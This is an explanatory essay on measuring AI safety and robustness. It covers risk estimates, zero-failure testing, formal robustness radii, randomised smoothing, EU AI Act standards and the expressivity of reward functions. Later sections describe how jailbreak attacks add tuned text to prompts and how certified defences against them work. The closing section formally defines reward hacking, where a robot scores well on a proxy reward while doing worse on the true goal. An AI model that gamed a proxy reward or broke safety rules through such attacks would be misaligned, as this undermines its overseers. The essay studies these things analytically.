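Ability tests tend to rank models similarly, so one scale works tolerably for ability, but safety tests often rank them differently. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung" concepts for concepts like poverty that have fuzzy boundaries and too many aspects for one metric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think such concepts need a table of indices, or different measures for different purposes. Safety seems to be a Ballung concept. Scales for its parts may still be possible, and compliance with plainly harmful requests is a promising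 candidate because two tests of it ranked models fairly similarly.

The Rasch model has no finite ability estimate, θ, for a person who answers every question correctly, because a higher value always fits the answers better. Safety testers hope for records without failures, so this method can't separate the systems they most want to compare.

Safety also lacks a natural unit of difficulty. A task that takes an expert eight hours is usually harder than one that takes ten minutes, but it is unclear what would make one harmful request harder to refuse than another. The hours an expert needs to break a system might measure its resistance to attack, but they would not cover unintended harm.

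A good fit also doesn't show what a scale measures. The psychologist Joel Michell objects that researchers in his field assume traits such as ability are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that item response theory does test it, since a model that assumes a quantity can fail to fit the data. On that view, the mismatched gaps above are useful because they show that the two benchmarks don't measure a single quantity called safety.

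### Multiplying probability by severity

Engineers often compare designs without a single scale of safety. They list what could go wrong, estimate the probability p(s) and the severity c(s) of each scenario s, and add up the products:

expected harm = Σ p(s) · c(s)

This is the core of probabilistic risk assessment. Yu and colleagues adapt the probability half of it to chatbots. A refusal rate comes from test requests, so they multiply the share not refused by how common that kind of request is in real use:

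estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Their example takes Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT interactions. Two of the four results they print in their main text don't follow from the formula. Here are the figures per million queries:

| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Queries per million | Exposure as printed | Exposure from the formula |
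|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,014 |

Their appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and with those rates the formula gives 11,504 for sexual content and 1,201 for violence. The main text therefore swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results but not their prevalence, which explains the mismatch. This matters because Yu and colleagues contrast hate with violence to show how much exposure can vary. Exposure to violence is about 160 times higher than exposure to hate in the printed figures, and about 17 times higher in the corrected ones.

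The idea still holds despite the error. Haiku refuses sexual content and violence at similar rates, but exposure to sexual content is nearly ten times as high because people ask for it much more often.

Yu and colleagues say the conversion preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, but adding categories together can reverse the ranking. On their figures, Claude 3 Opus refuses more than the small Llama 3 model on average across the four categories, 85% against 83%. But it refuses sexual content, the most common category, less often, so its total exposure is about 20,000 per million queries, against 13,700 for Llama.

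That total counts every unrefused request as equally harmful. Llama answers more of the self-harm requests, about 50 per million queries compared with 11 for the other model. If one such answer does more than about 160 times as much harm as an answer in any other category, Llama is the riskier model. The refusal data don't measure how much harm an answer does. Both sets of figures also assume that real requests resemble the benchmark's and that every response other than a refusal is harmful.

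Money can stand in for severity in some cases. Yu and colleagues estimate the annual copyright liability of a platform with 10,000 queries a day as follows:

- 0.6% of relevant attacks succeed.
- About 1% of queries are such attacks.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim.
- A typical award is $31,591.

The product, over about 3.6 million queries a year, is roughly $10,000. They present it as an order-of-magnitude illustration, but it is probably too low even for that. The formula requires the average award, but $31,591 is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If awards follow the bell curve that their spread suggests on that scale, the average is about 13 times as high, because a few awards are enormous. Severity estimates often have this problem because rare, terrible cases dominate the average, and there is the least data on them.

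Risk is also only one way to summarise the same facts. Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, describe a power grid with a 10% chance of a blackout that loses 15 megawatt-hours and a 1% chance of one that loses 1,000. There are two designs for the grid, one that prevents the small blackout and one that prevents the large one.

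| Design | Expected loss (MWh) | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.5 | 11% |
| Prevent the small blackout | 10.0 | 1% |
| Prevent the large blackout | 1.5 | 10% |

Engineers choosing between preventing a large blackout and preventing a small one would choose the large one if they ranked by expected loss and the small one if they ranked by reliability. Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that scenarios, likelihoods and consequences produce no ranking until somebody decides how to interpret them. This weakens the claim that risk assessment needs no definition of safety. Engineers can postpone a general definition, but they still have to decide what counts as a failure and how bad each failure is.

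### What a test without failures can show

Estimating a small probability by testing takes a great many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Passing 1,000 trials without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The trials can't rank two systems that both pass all 1,000, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. Testers need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million. The platform in the copyright example would take 300 days to receive that many queries, and somebody would have to judge every answer.

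Risk assessment can reduce the number of trials needed. If only one query in 100 could lead to the failure, a rate of one in a million queries is the same as one in 10,000 of the dangerous ones, so 30,000 trials on dangerous queries are enough. This depends on knowing which queries are dangerous. If harmless-looking queries can also set off the failure, the bound is wrong and the test will not reveal the error. A mathematical proof could bound the rate without sampling for the few systems and properties where one is available.

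The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Sending 100 prompts 30,000 times each yields three million answers, but it tests only 100 prompts. The formula suits parts that wear out at random, whereas Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a design flaw and recur whenever the conditions that trigger it do. A chatbot might fail nearly every time a user writes in a certain dialect. If the test has no prompts in that dialect, three million trials without a failure provide no evidence about how often the chatbot fails for those users.

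This supports Khlaaf's demand for a stated operating domain. "Fewer than one failure in a million" is meaningful only for a described set of users and tasks, because without that description nobody can say what the trials should be sampled from.

### Safety in use

The engineer Nancy Leveson and others in system safety hold that safety is a property of a whole system in operation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, where they treat robustness, alignment and benchmark scores as properties of a component. Good components are necessary, but accidents also happen when every component works as specified, because of how the components and the people interact.

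In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Even a well-defined safety score from the tanker would not have measured the subsystem's safety in the MAX-8.

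The developers of one healthcare model used past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill people were when choosing patients for extra care. In the US, far less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it, because the error lay in the link between spending and illness.

Kroll and colleagues are also wary of risk estimates made by multiplying the failure probabilities of a system's parts. Organisations often assume that each probability is low, sometimes on the manufacturer's word, and the small result gives them a false sense of control.

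If this view is right, "model A is safer than model B" is incomplete unless it specifies the use. Suppose a hospital tries two models that draft prescriptions. The first makes errors in 2% of drafts, but they are obvious and nurses catch 90% of them. The second makes errors in 1%, but they look plausible and nurses catch half. Harmful errors reach patients in 0.2% of cases with the first model and 0.5% with the second, even though a test of the models alone would favor the second.

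Buyers can reasonably reply that they usually choose a component while the rest of the system stays as it is. The hospital already has its nurses and procedures, and wants to know which model to add. It can answer that question with the 0.2% and 0.5% figures. The systems view still allows quantitative comparison, but it requires measurements from the ward rather than from the model alone, and these are more expensive to collect and apply less well to other hospitals. It also gives no reason to wait for a formal definition of a safe model, since on this view a model by itself can't be safe or unsafe.

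### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that testers should state exactly what they did and that people may revise their concepts as they learn. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) calls for improving measuring instruments through repeated refinement, and also says that a science needs testable theories.

The two sides disagree about whether a provisional definition is good enough for ranking systems. Those who want the definition first would use early scores only to work towards one. Those who favour iteration think a ranking can be as provisional as the definition behind it. They would let people act on it, and expect the mistakes people discover to improve both the ranking and the definition.

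The other disagreement is about which decisions the numbers have to support. A team choosing which of two chatbots to examine first can use a rough score, because it loses only a few days if it chooses wrong. Perrier has in mind regulators, who might set licensing thresholds that a company must meet. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's change of tasks could move an unchanged model across that threshold, and the company could reasonably ask which set of tasks the law meant.

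## How far has robustness been formalised?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no number or formula. Researchers have many exact formulas but no agreement on which to use. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined" because each subfield means something different by it.

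Some meanings of robustness differ in what changes. Leech and colleagues' definition for learners is about changes to the training data, and another common one is about errors in a model's own parameters. In the aviation software standard DO-178C, robustness is how well software keeps operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). Most formal work is about how a trained model's answers respond to changes in its inputs, which can itself be defined in several ways.

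### Definitions for a trained model

Let f(x) be the model's answer for an input x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two inputs.

- A model has local robustness at x within distance ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- The robust radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different answer.
- Robust accuracy is the share of cases, drawn from some distribution P, that the model gets right and would still get right after any change of size ε or less.
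- Robustness to a shift is how little the model's accuracy falls when the cases come from a new distribution P′ instead of P.

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, prefer to define robustness without reference to correctness. Under their definition, as under Wing's, a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Robust accuracy does count correctness, but a useless model can still score well on it. If 90% of pneumonia patients survive, a model that predicts survival for everyone has a robust accuracy of 90% at every ε, and a useful model may well score lower.

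Tibo and colleagues also want the definition to be independent of any attack program. In their view, an attack success rate is an estimate of robustness, and a better attack changes the estimate but not the robustness.

They prove a simple link between robustness and accuracy for shifts that come from random changes to the inputs. Suppose a model's accuracy was α before the shift. If the changes alter the correct answer in at most a share λ of cases, and alter the model's answer in a share δ, its accuracy afterwards is at least

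α − λ − δ

For example, if λ = 2% and δ = 5%, a model that was right 90% of the time is still right at least 83% of the time.

This guarantee assumes that only the inputs change, so it wouldn't have covered the asthma problem, where the correct answers would change while the records at admission stayed the same. Every patient's robust radius would also stay the same. The hospital could detect the danger only through a fall in accuracy, and it would have to send asthmatics home to measure that fall.

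Papers that define robustness differently can also appear to disagree about facts. Tibo and colleagues cite one paper that found a conflict between robustness and accuracy, and another that found no conflict as long as the altered inputs still resemble real data. They attribute such differences mainly to how each team defined robustness.

### A ranking that depends on the distance

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total score is above zero. Suppose classifier A has weights 3 and 4 and a score of 5 for some patient, while B has weights 1 and 0 and a score of 0.9. The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to the inputs that brings the score to zero.

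With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, A's score falls fastest when the input moves directly against A's weights. It then falls by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance, so A's radius is 5/5 = 1. B's radius is 0.9/1 = 0.9.

Another common distance is the largest change to any one input. Both inputs can change by the full amount at once, so A's score can fall by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit of distance, and its radius is only 5/7 ≈ 0.71. B's score doesn't depend on the second input, so its radius is still 0.9.

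| Distance | Usual symbol | Radius of A | Radius of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | L2 | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| Largest change to one input | L∞ | 0.71 | 0.9 | B |
| Sum of the changes | L1 | 1.25 | 0.9 | A |
| Number of inputs changed | L0 | 1 | 1 | neither |

Changing the units can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the second input is haemoglobin in grams per litre, and the hospital switches to grams per decilitre. The recorded numbers become ten times smaller, so A needs a weight of 40 instead of 4 on that input to produce the same outputs. A's Euclidean radius falls from 1 to about 0.12, well below B's, although neither classifier's output has changed for any patient.

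Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, describe distance metrics as "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world". They add that a good metric is very hard to design for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

Even with an agreed distance, the ranking of two models can depend on the value of ε. Suppose model C classifies 90% of patients correctly, with a radius of 0.5 for each, and model D classifies 80% correctly, with a radius of 2. C has higher robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, but D has higher robust accuracy at ε = 1. Tibo and colleagues describe plotting robustness as a curve against ε and taking the area under it. This gives a single number but weights every value of ε equally.

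### Certifying a radius with random noise

The radius of a neural network has no formula as simple as 5/7, and finding it exactly is usually infeasible, but researchers can bound it above and below. If an attack finds an input at distance 0.3 that gets a different answer, the radius is at most 0.3. A certificate is a proof that the radius is at least some value.

Some verification tools produce certificates by analysing the network's internal calculations. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, needs only the network's answers:

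1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on all the copies and return the most common answer.
3. Use the votes to calculate p, a cautious lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets that answer.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the Euclidean radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 if p = 0.9 and 1.16 if p = 0.99.

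The method works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, explain that the proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best possible statistical test. In the worst case, the boundary between two answers is flat, like a linear classifier's. For classifier A, a noisy copy keeps its answer with probability Φ(1/σ), so the formula gives σ · (1/σ) = 1, exactly the radius calculated above.

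A certificate of this kind applies to the smoothed system, which votes over many noisy copies of the input, and not to the original network. The radius it can certify also depends on the number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above about 0.993, so with σ = 0.5 the method can't certify a radius above 1.23. As with the proven limits in differential privacy, a system with a smaller certified radius may be more robust than one with a larger radius.

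### Where image classifiers stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers mainly by their robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It has a separate ranking for each threat model, defined here by a distance and a value of ε. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the leaders as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

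| Images | Largest change allowed | Leader's accuracy on unaltered images | Leader's robust accuracy | Best accuracy of any ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value (L∞) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (L2) | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value (L∞) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value (L∞) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

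All four leaders use the same 2024 method, and the leaderboard has no newer entries. The two CIFAR-10 rows differ partly because one threat allows larger changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 allowed in the second row.

Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy. Across 186 robust models, Bunzel found that accuracy on unaltered images averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the ranking. He deliberately doesn't combine accuracy and robust accuracy into one score, so many pairs of models stay unranked until a buyer decides how likely an attack is.

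The robust accuracies in the table are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 published defences, robust accuracy came out lower in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Another attack later beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. RobustBench therefore accepts outside evaluations and aims to show the lowest figure anyone has found for each model.

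A high rank under one threat model is also weak evidence of robustness under others. Talluri describes a study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### What is a small change to a sentence?

The choice of distance for images is debatable, but people can agree that changing every colour value by 3% rarely turns a cat into a dog, so a good classifier should give the same answer after such a change. Text has no similar rule. Adding one character to "give 5 mg" produces "give 50 mg", which should get a very different response from a good model, whereas "administer five milligrams" should get the same response as the original instruction even though nearly every character has changed.

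Counting edits therefore does not measure change in meaning, and there is no accepted unit for meaning. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, and the distance between two lists can be calculated, but each model has its own lists. A change that is small for one model may be large for another, so these distances are a poor basis for comparing the two.

The noise used for images doesn't carry over to text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Robustness also requires a definition of "the same answer", since a chatbot can word one answer in many ways. The certificates offered so far rely on a judge to reduce each response to a verdict, such as "refused" or "complied", so the judge's mistakes affect the guarantee.

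### Certificates for language models

According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), SmoothLLM, from 2023, provided the first formal certificate against attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Many attacks add carefully tuned text to the prompt, which random changes tend to disrupt.

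The certificate assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this on two small chatbots and found that the attack's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The curves they fitted level off at about 1% and 4%, so no value of k makes the assumption true on those curves.

Their revised version assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. In one of their examples, k is 6, ε is 5%, and the attacker added 100 of the prompt's 240 characters. The defence changes 24 of the 240 at random, and the chance that at least six of those changes land in the attacker's text is about 98%. Multiplying by 95% gives a 93% chance that a single copy defeats the attack. With ten copies, their formula implies that the attack gets through about once in 50,000 tries.

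That last step treats the copies as independent, although all ten contain the same attack. If 5% of attacks survive any random changes and the rest never do, 5% get through however many copies are used. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defence, and it has to be recalibrated for each model and type of attack.

Cheng and colleagues instead certify against a limited number of changed tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Their system hides most of the user's tokens, gets a verdict based on the rest, repeats this with other random selections, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker has changed R of the N tokens and each vote is based on k of them, the share of votes that include no changed token is

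s = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. In the worst case, every other vote goes the attacker's way. The verdict is therefore certain to survive only if its original lead is greater than 2(1 − s). With 50 tokens and 10 visible at a time, even a unanimous vote can't guarantee safety against more than three changed tokens.

The algorithm in the paper requires a lead of only 1 − 2s, which isn't enough. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each vote is based on one of them, and six of the ten produce a refusal. The algorithm certifies this prompt against five changes, but changing two of those six tokens can turn a 6–4 vote for refusing into a 6–4 vote for complying. The paper's measured results don't depend on this formula. On Llama 3, one family of automated attacks succeeded 84.2% of the time before the defence and 1.2% after it. Even a corrected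 certificate would not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates to conversations. It defines robustness over k turns as the lowest probability, across all permitted attackers, that every turn stays safe. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever came before, the whole conversation is safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this lower bound stays above 90% for only two turns and falls to 60% for 10 turns and 8% for 50.

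They offer two ways to raise these figures. One groups similar points in conversations into clusters and assumes that a conversation seldom moves between clusters. In their example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%. But the attacker writes half of the conversation and may be able to force more moves.

The other replaces p with β, the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its safety margin. They say this helps when β is greater than p. But p is the probability that a turn stays safe at all, so β can exceed it only if somebody has underestimated p.

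In their main tests, Liu and colleagues allowed the attacker to change five characters in each message. They acknowledge that real multi-turn attacks work by gradually changing the meaning, which the certificate doesn't cover. They also tried such an attack on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the certified minimum, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

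### Robustness in European law and standards

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the same paragraph of the article has no such rule for robustness.

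The EU AI Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical rules. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the law's wording and want its terms brought closer to those of machine learning research.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examined the standards then available. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, but only for neural networks, so it can't support a comparison with learned rules. Part 1 is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no system could literally do. Part 2 covers formal methods, but Europe had not adopted it. A planned Part 3 was to cover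 adversarial attacks and distribution shift.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies compared AUC before and after the change, but a good result in one is not evidence of robustness to the kind of change tested in the other.

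They propose shared terms for all systems, separate standards for each field listing the changes that matter there, and a repository of tests that people can keep up to date. Separate standards are sensible because a hospital and a carmaker face different changes. They would also mean giving up a single robustness score for comparing systems in different fields, though the score in the linear example depended on the analyst's choices anyway.

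The standards were originally due in April 2025. The Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), but it covers quality management rather than robustness. Before that announcement, at least, no company could show that its system was robust enough by following a harmonised standard.

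The rest of the timetable has moved too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a Commission plan to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four and to clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications" as a fallback. In November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are written, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

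### The four tests applied to robustness

| Measure | Exact? | Computable on real systems? | Same meaning across kinds of system? | Tracks real failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust radius | yes, given a distance and units | exactly for linear models, usually only limits for large networks | yes, if the systems take the same inputs | only failures caused by small changes in that distance |
| Robust accuracy | yes, given ε and a distribution as well | attacks give upper limits and certificates give lower ones | yes, if the systems take the same inputs | only failures caused by changes of size ε or less |
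| Fall in accuracy after a shift | yes, given both distributions | yes, with correct answers for cases from both | yes, if the systems do the same task | yes for that shift, not for others |
| Language-model certificates | yes, given a judge and a limit on edits | yes, by sampling, if the assumptions hold | only with the same judge and the same limit | poorly, since attackers can rewrite a message |

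The radius and robust accuracy depend only on a model's inputs and outputs, so people can calculate them for a rule list as well as a network. They suit systems that face tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs, but Tocchetti and colleagues note that natural changes, such as noise in a dark photograph, are more likely in practice.

For most buyers, the fall in accuracy after a shift is the more useful comparison. A hospital could test the pneumonia rules and the neural network on the same patients from elsewhere, and whichever lost less accuracy would be more robust to that shift.

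## Can the ease of specifying what a system should do be measured?

Every measure of robustness assumes that somebody has already stated how the system should behave. Specifiability concerns that earlier step. It combines three things that can vary separately: whether a language can express the requirement at all, how much work it takes a person to express it, and whether the trained system meets it. For example, it is easy to tell a chatbot in one sentence never to recommend a drug dose, but the chatbot may still recommend one.

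### What rewards can't express

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and the system learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much total reward as possible. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) asks which tasks Markov reward functions can express. One definition it uses for a task is a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more reward than every unacceptable policy. No Markov reward function can express one such task with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

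Suppose a robot visits each of two pumps once, switches it on or off, and should leave exactly one running. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards at the two pumps.

- Running only pump 1 has to beat running neither, so r₁(on) + r₂(off) > r₁(off) + r₂(off), which means r₁(on) > r₁(off).
- Running only pump 2 has to beat running both, so r₁(off) + r₂(on) > r₁(on) + r₂(on), which means r₁(off) > r₁(on).

No numbers satisfy both conditions. "At least one pump running" is easier to specify. A reward of 1 for each running pump gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable policies score higher than the bad one. But no reward function can make those three tie for best without making "neither" tie too. The robot will therefore learn to run both pumps, even if the designer didn't care whether it ran one or two.

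*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for a set of policies to be the best ones under some reward function. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and every combination of allowed actions must be acceptable. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition for the same reason as the pumps. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails if it is meant to be the only best policy.

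Giving the robot a memory solves the pump problem. If its state at pump 2 includes what it did at pump 1, the designer can reward it for doing the opposite. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their counterexamples by constructing new states. Whether a designer can express a requirement therefore depends on how they describe the world to the system.

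Abel and colleagues also measured the share of tasks that a reward function can express. They wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, and ran it on 200 random tasks at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

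That share depends on how the tasks are sampled, and a hospital's requirements are not a random set of policies. It also depends on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a reward function that expresses it in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so designers may need to know in advance where the system will operate.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

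In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared Markovian rewards with 16 other methods of specifying objectives. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself.

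The result is only a partial order. For example, linear temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, while reward machines give the reward a small memory. Each can express a task that the other can't, so neither ranks above the other. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the methods at the top of the order are too hard to optimise in general. One very expressive method needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 functions for a world with 100 states and four actions.

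This order ranks languages for stating objectives, not the systems that learn from them. It covers only objectives that rank policies in a finite environment. A logic-based learner that classifies patients has no such policies, and a chatbot's instructions in English don't define an exact ranking, so the order can't compare either one with a reinforcement learner.

Formal languages also have trouble with anything people recognise by sight. A proof that a self-driving car avoids pedestrians would have to cover every image that contains one, and Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, point out that nobody has an exact description of what a pedestrian looks like. They propose using a simulator g, which turns settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, into an image g(s). If f is the car's software and Φ the safety requirement, the specification becomes

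for every s, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

This is exact, but it covers only the simulator's pedestrians. The instruction "Don't hit pedestrians" covers real ones, but the reader has to decide the borderline cases. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, lists languages for rich, context-dependent safety specifications as an open research direction.

### Counting symbols and questions

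The difficulty of specifying what a system should do could be measured by description length, which is the number of symbols in the shortest statement of the specification. Another option is to count the questions a person must answer before the system can infer what they want.

Suppose the system knows that the person wants one of 1,024 rules. Each well-chosen yes/no question rules out half of the remaining rules, so ten correct answers are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For N equally likely rules, it takes about log₂ N answers.

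Identifying one rule among 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no questions at best. If the system can ask only "is it this rule?", it may need 1,023. If the person gets 10% of the answers wrong, each answer carries only about 0.53 bits of information, so near certainty takes at least 19 questions on average. Random examples can be slower still, because if the last two rules disagree about only 1% of cases, finding an example that separates them takes 100 examples on average.

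Description length depends on the language. "An odd number of the ten pumps is running" is a short sentence in English, but a language that can only list acceptable combinations needs 512 entries to express it. In a language with a symbol for "odd", the description would be shorter than the English sentence. Anyone can make a requirement look easy to specify by choosing a language that already has a word for it. Between two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than the whole specification.

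The effort of specifying a rule also depends on the person. A doctor might write a rule in English in a minute but need weeks of training to write it in temporal logic. The count of ten questions holds only if the right rule is on the list and the person can recognise it, but people often find out what they want only after seeing a system do something else.

Neither count is comparable across a logic-based learner, a reinforcement learner and a language model, because each takes its specification in a different language. Hours of work would apply to all three, but they would depend on the people and their tools as well as the system, so a comparison would need similar people and the same task.

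### How far is a proxy from the real goal?

When designers can't write down exactly what they want, they use a proxy reward function that they hope is close enough. The numerical distance between the proxy and true rewards is a poor measure of closeness. Suppose a robot can do one of three jobs, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 3. A proxy that assigns them 10, 20 and 30 leads to the same choices, while one that assigns them 3, 2 and 1 reverses the ranking, even though it is about twelve times closer to the true rewards in straight-line distance.

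EPIC, a distance from 2020, avoids this problem. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is better, such as a bonus for approaching a goal that the robot loses again when it moves away. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two reward functions, over a chosen distribution of situations, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The proxy of 10, 20 and 30 has ρ = 1 and a distance of 0, while the reversed one has ρ = −1 and a distance of 1. STARC, a family of distances from 2023, also standardises the two functions before comparing them. A STARC distance gives provable upper and lower bounds on how much true reward a system could lose in the worst case by improving its proxy score.

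Computing either distance requires the true reward function, and designers who had that function wouldn't need a proxy. Researchers can use these distances in test problems where they have written the true reward themselves, but they can't use them to compare a reinforcement learner with a system that has no reward function.

### Proxies that can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy can ever mislead. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

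J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

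That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans any other room, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The first policy scores higher than the second on the proxy reward (0.6 to 0.5) but lower on the true reward (0.6 to 1.5).

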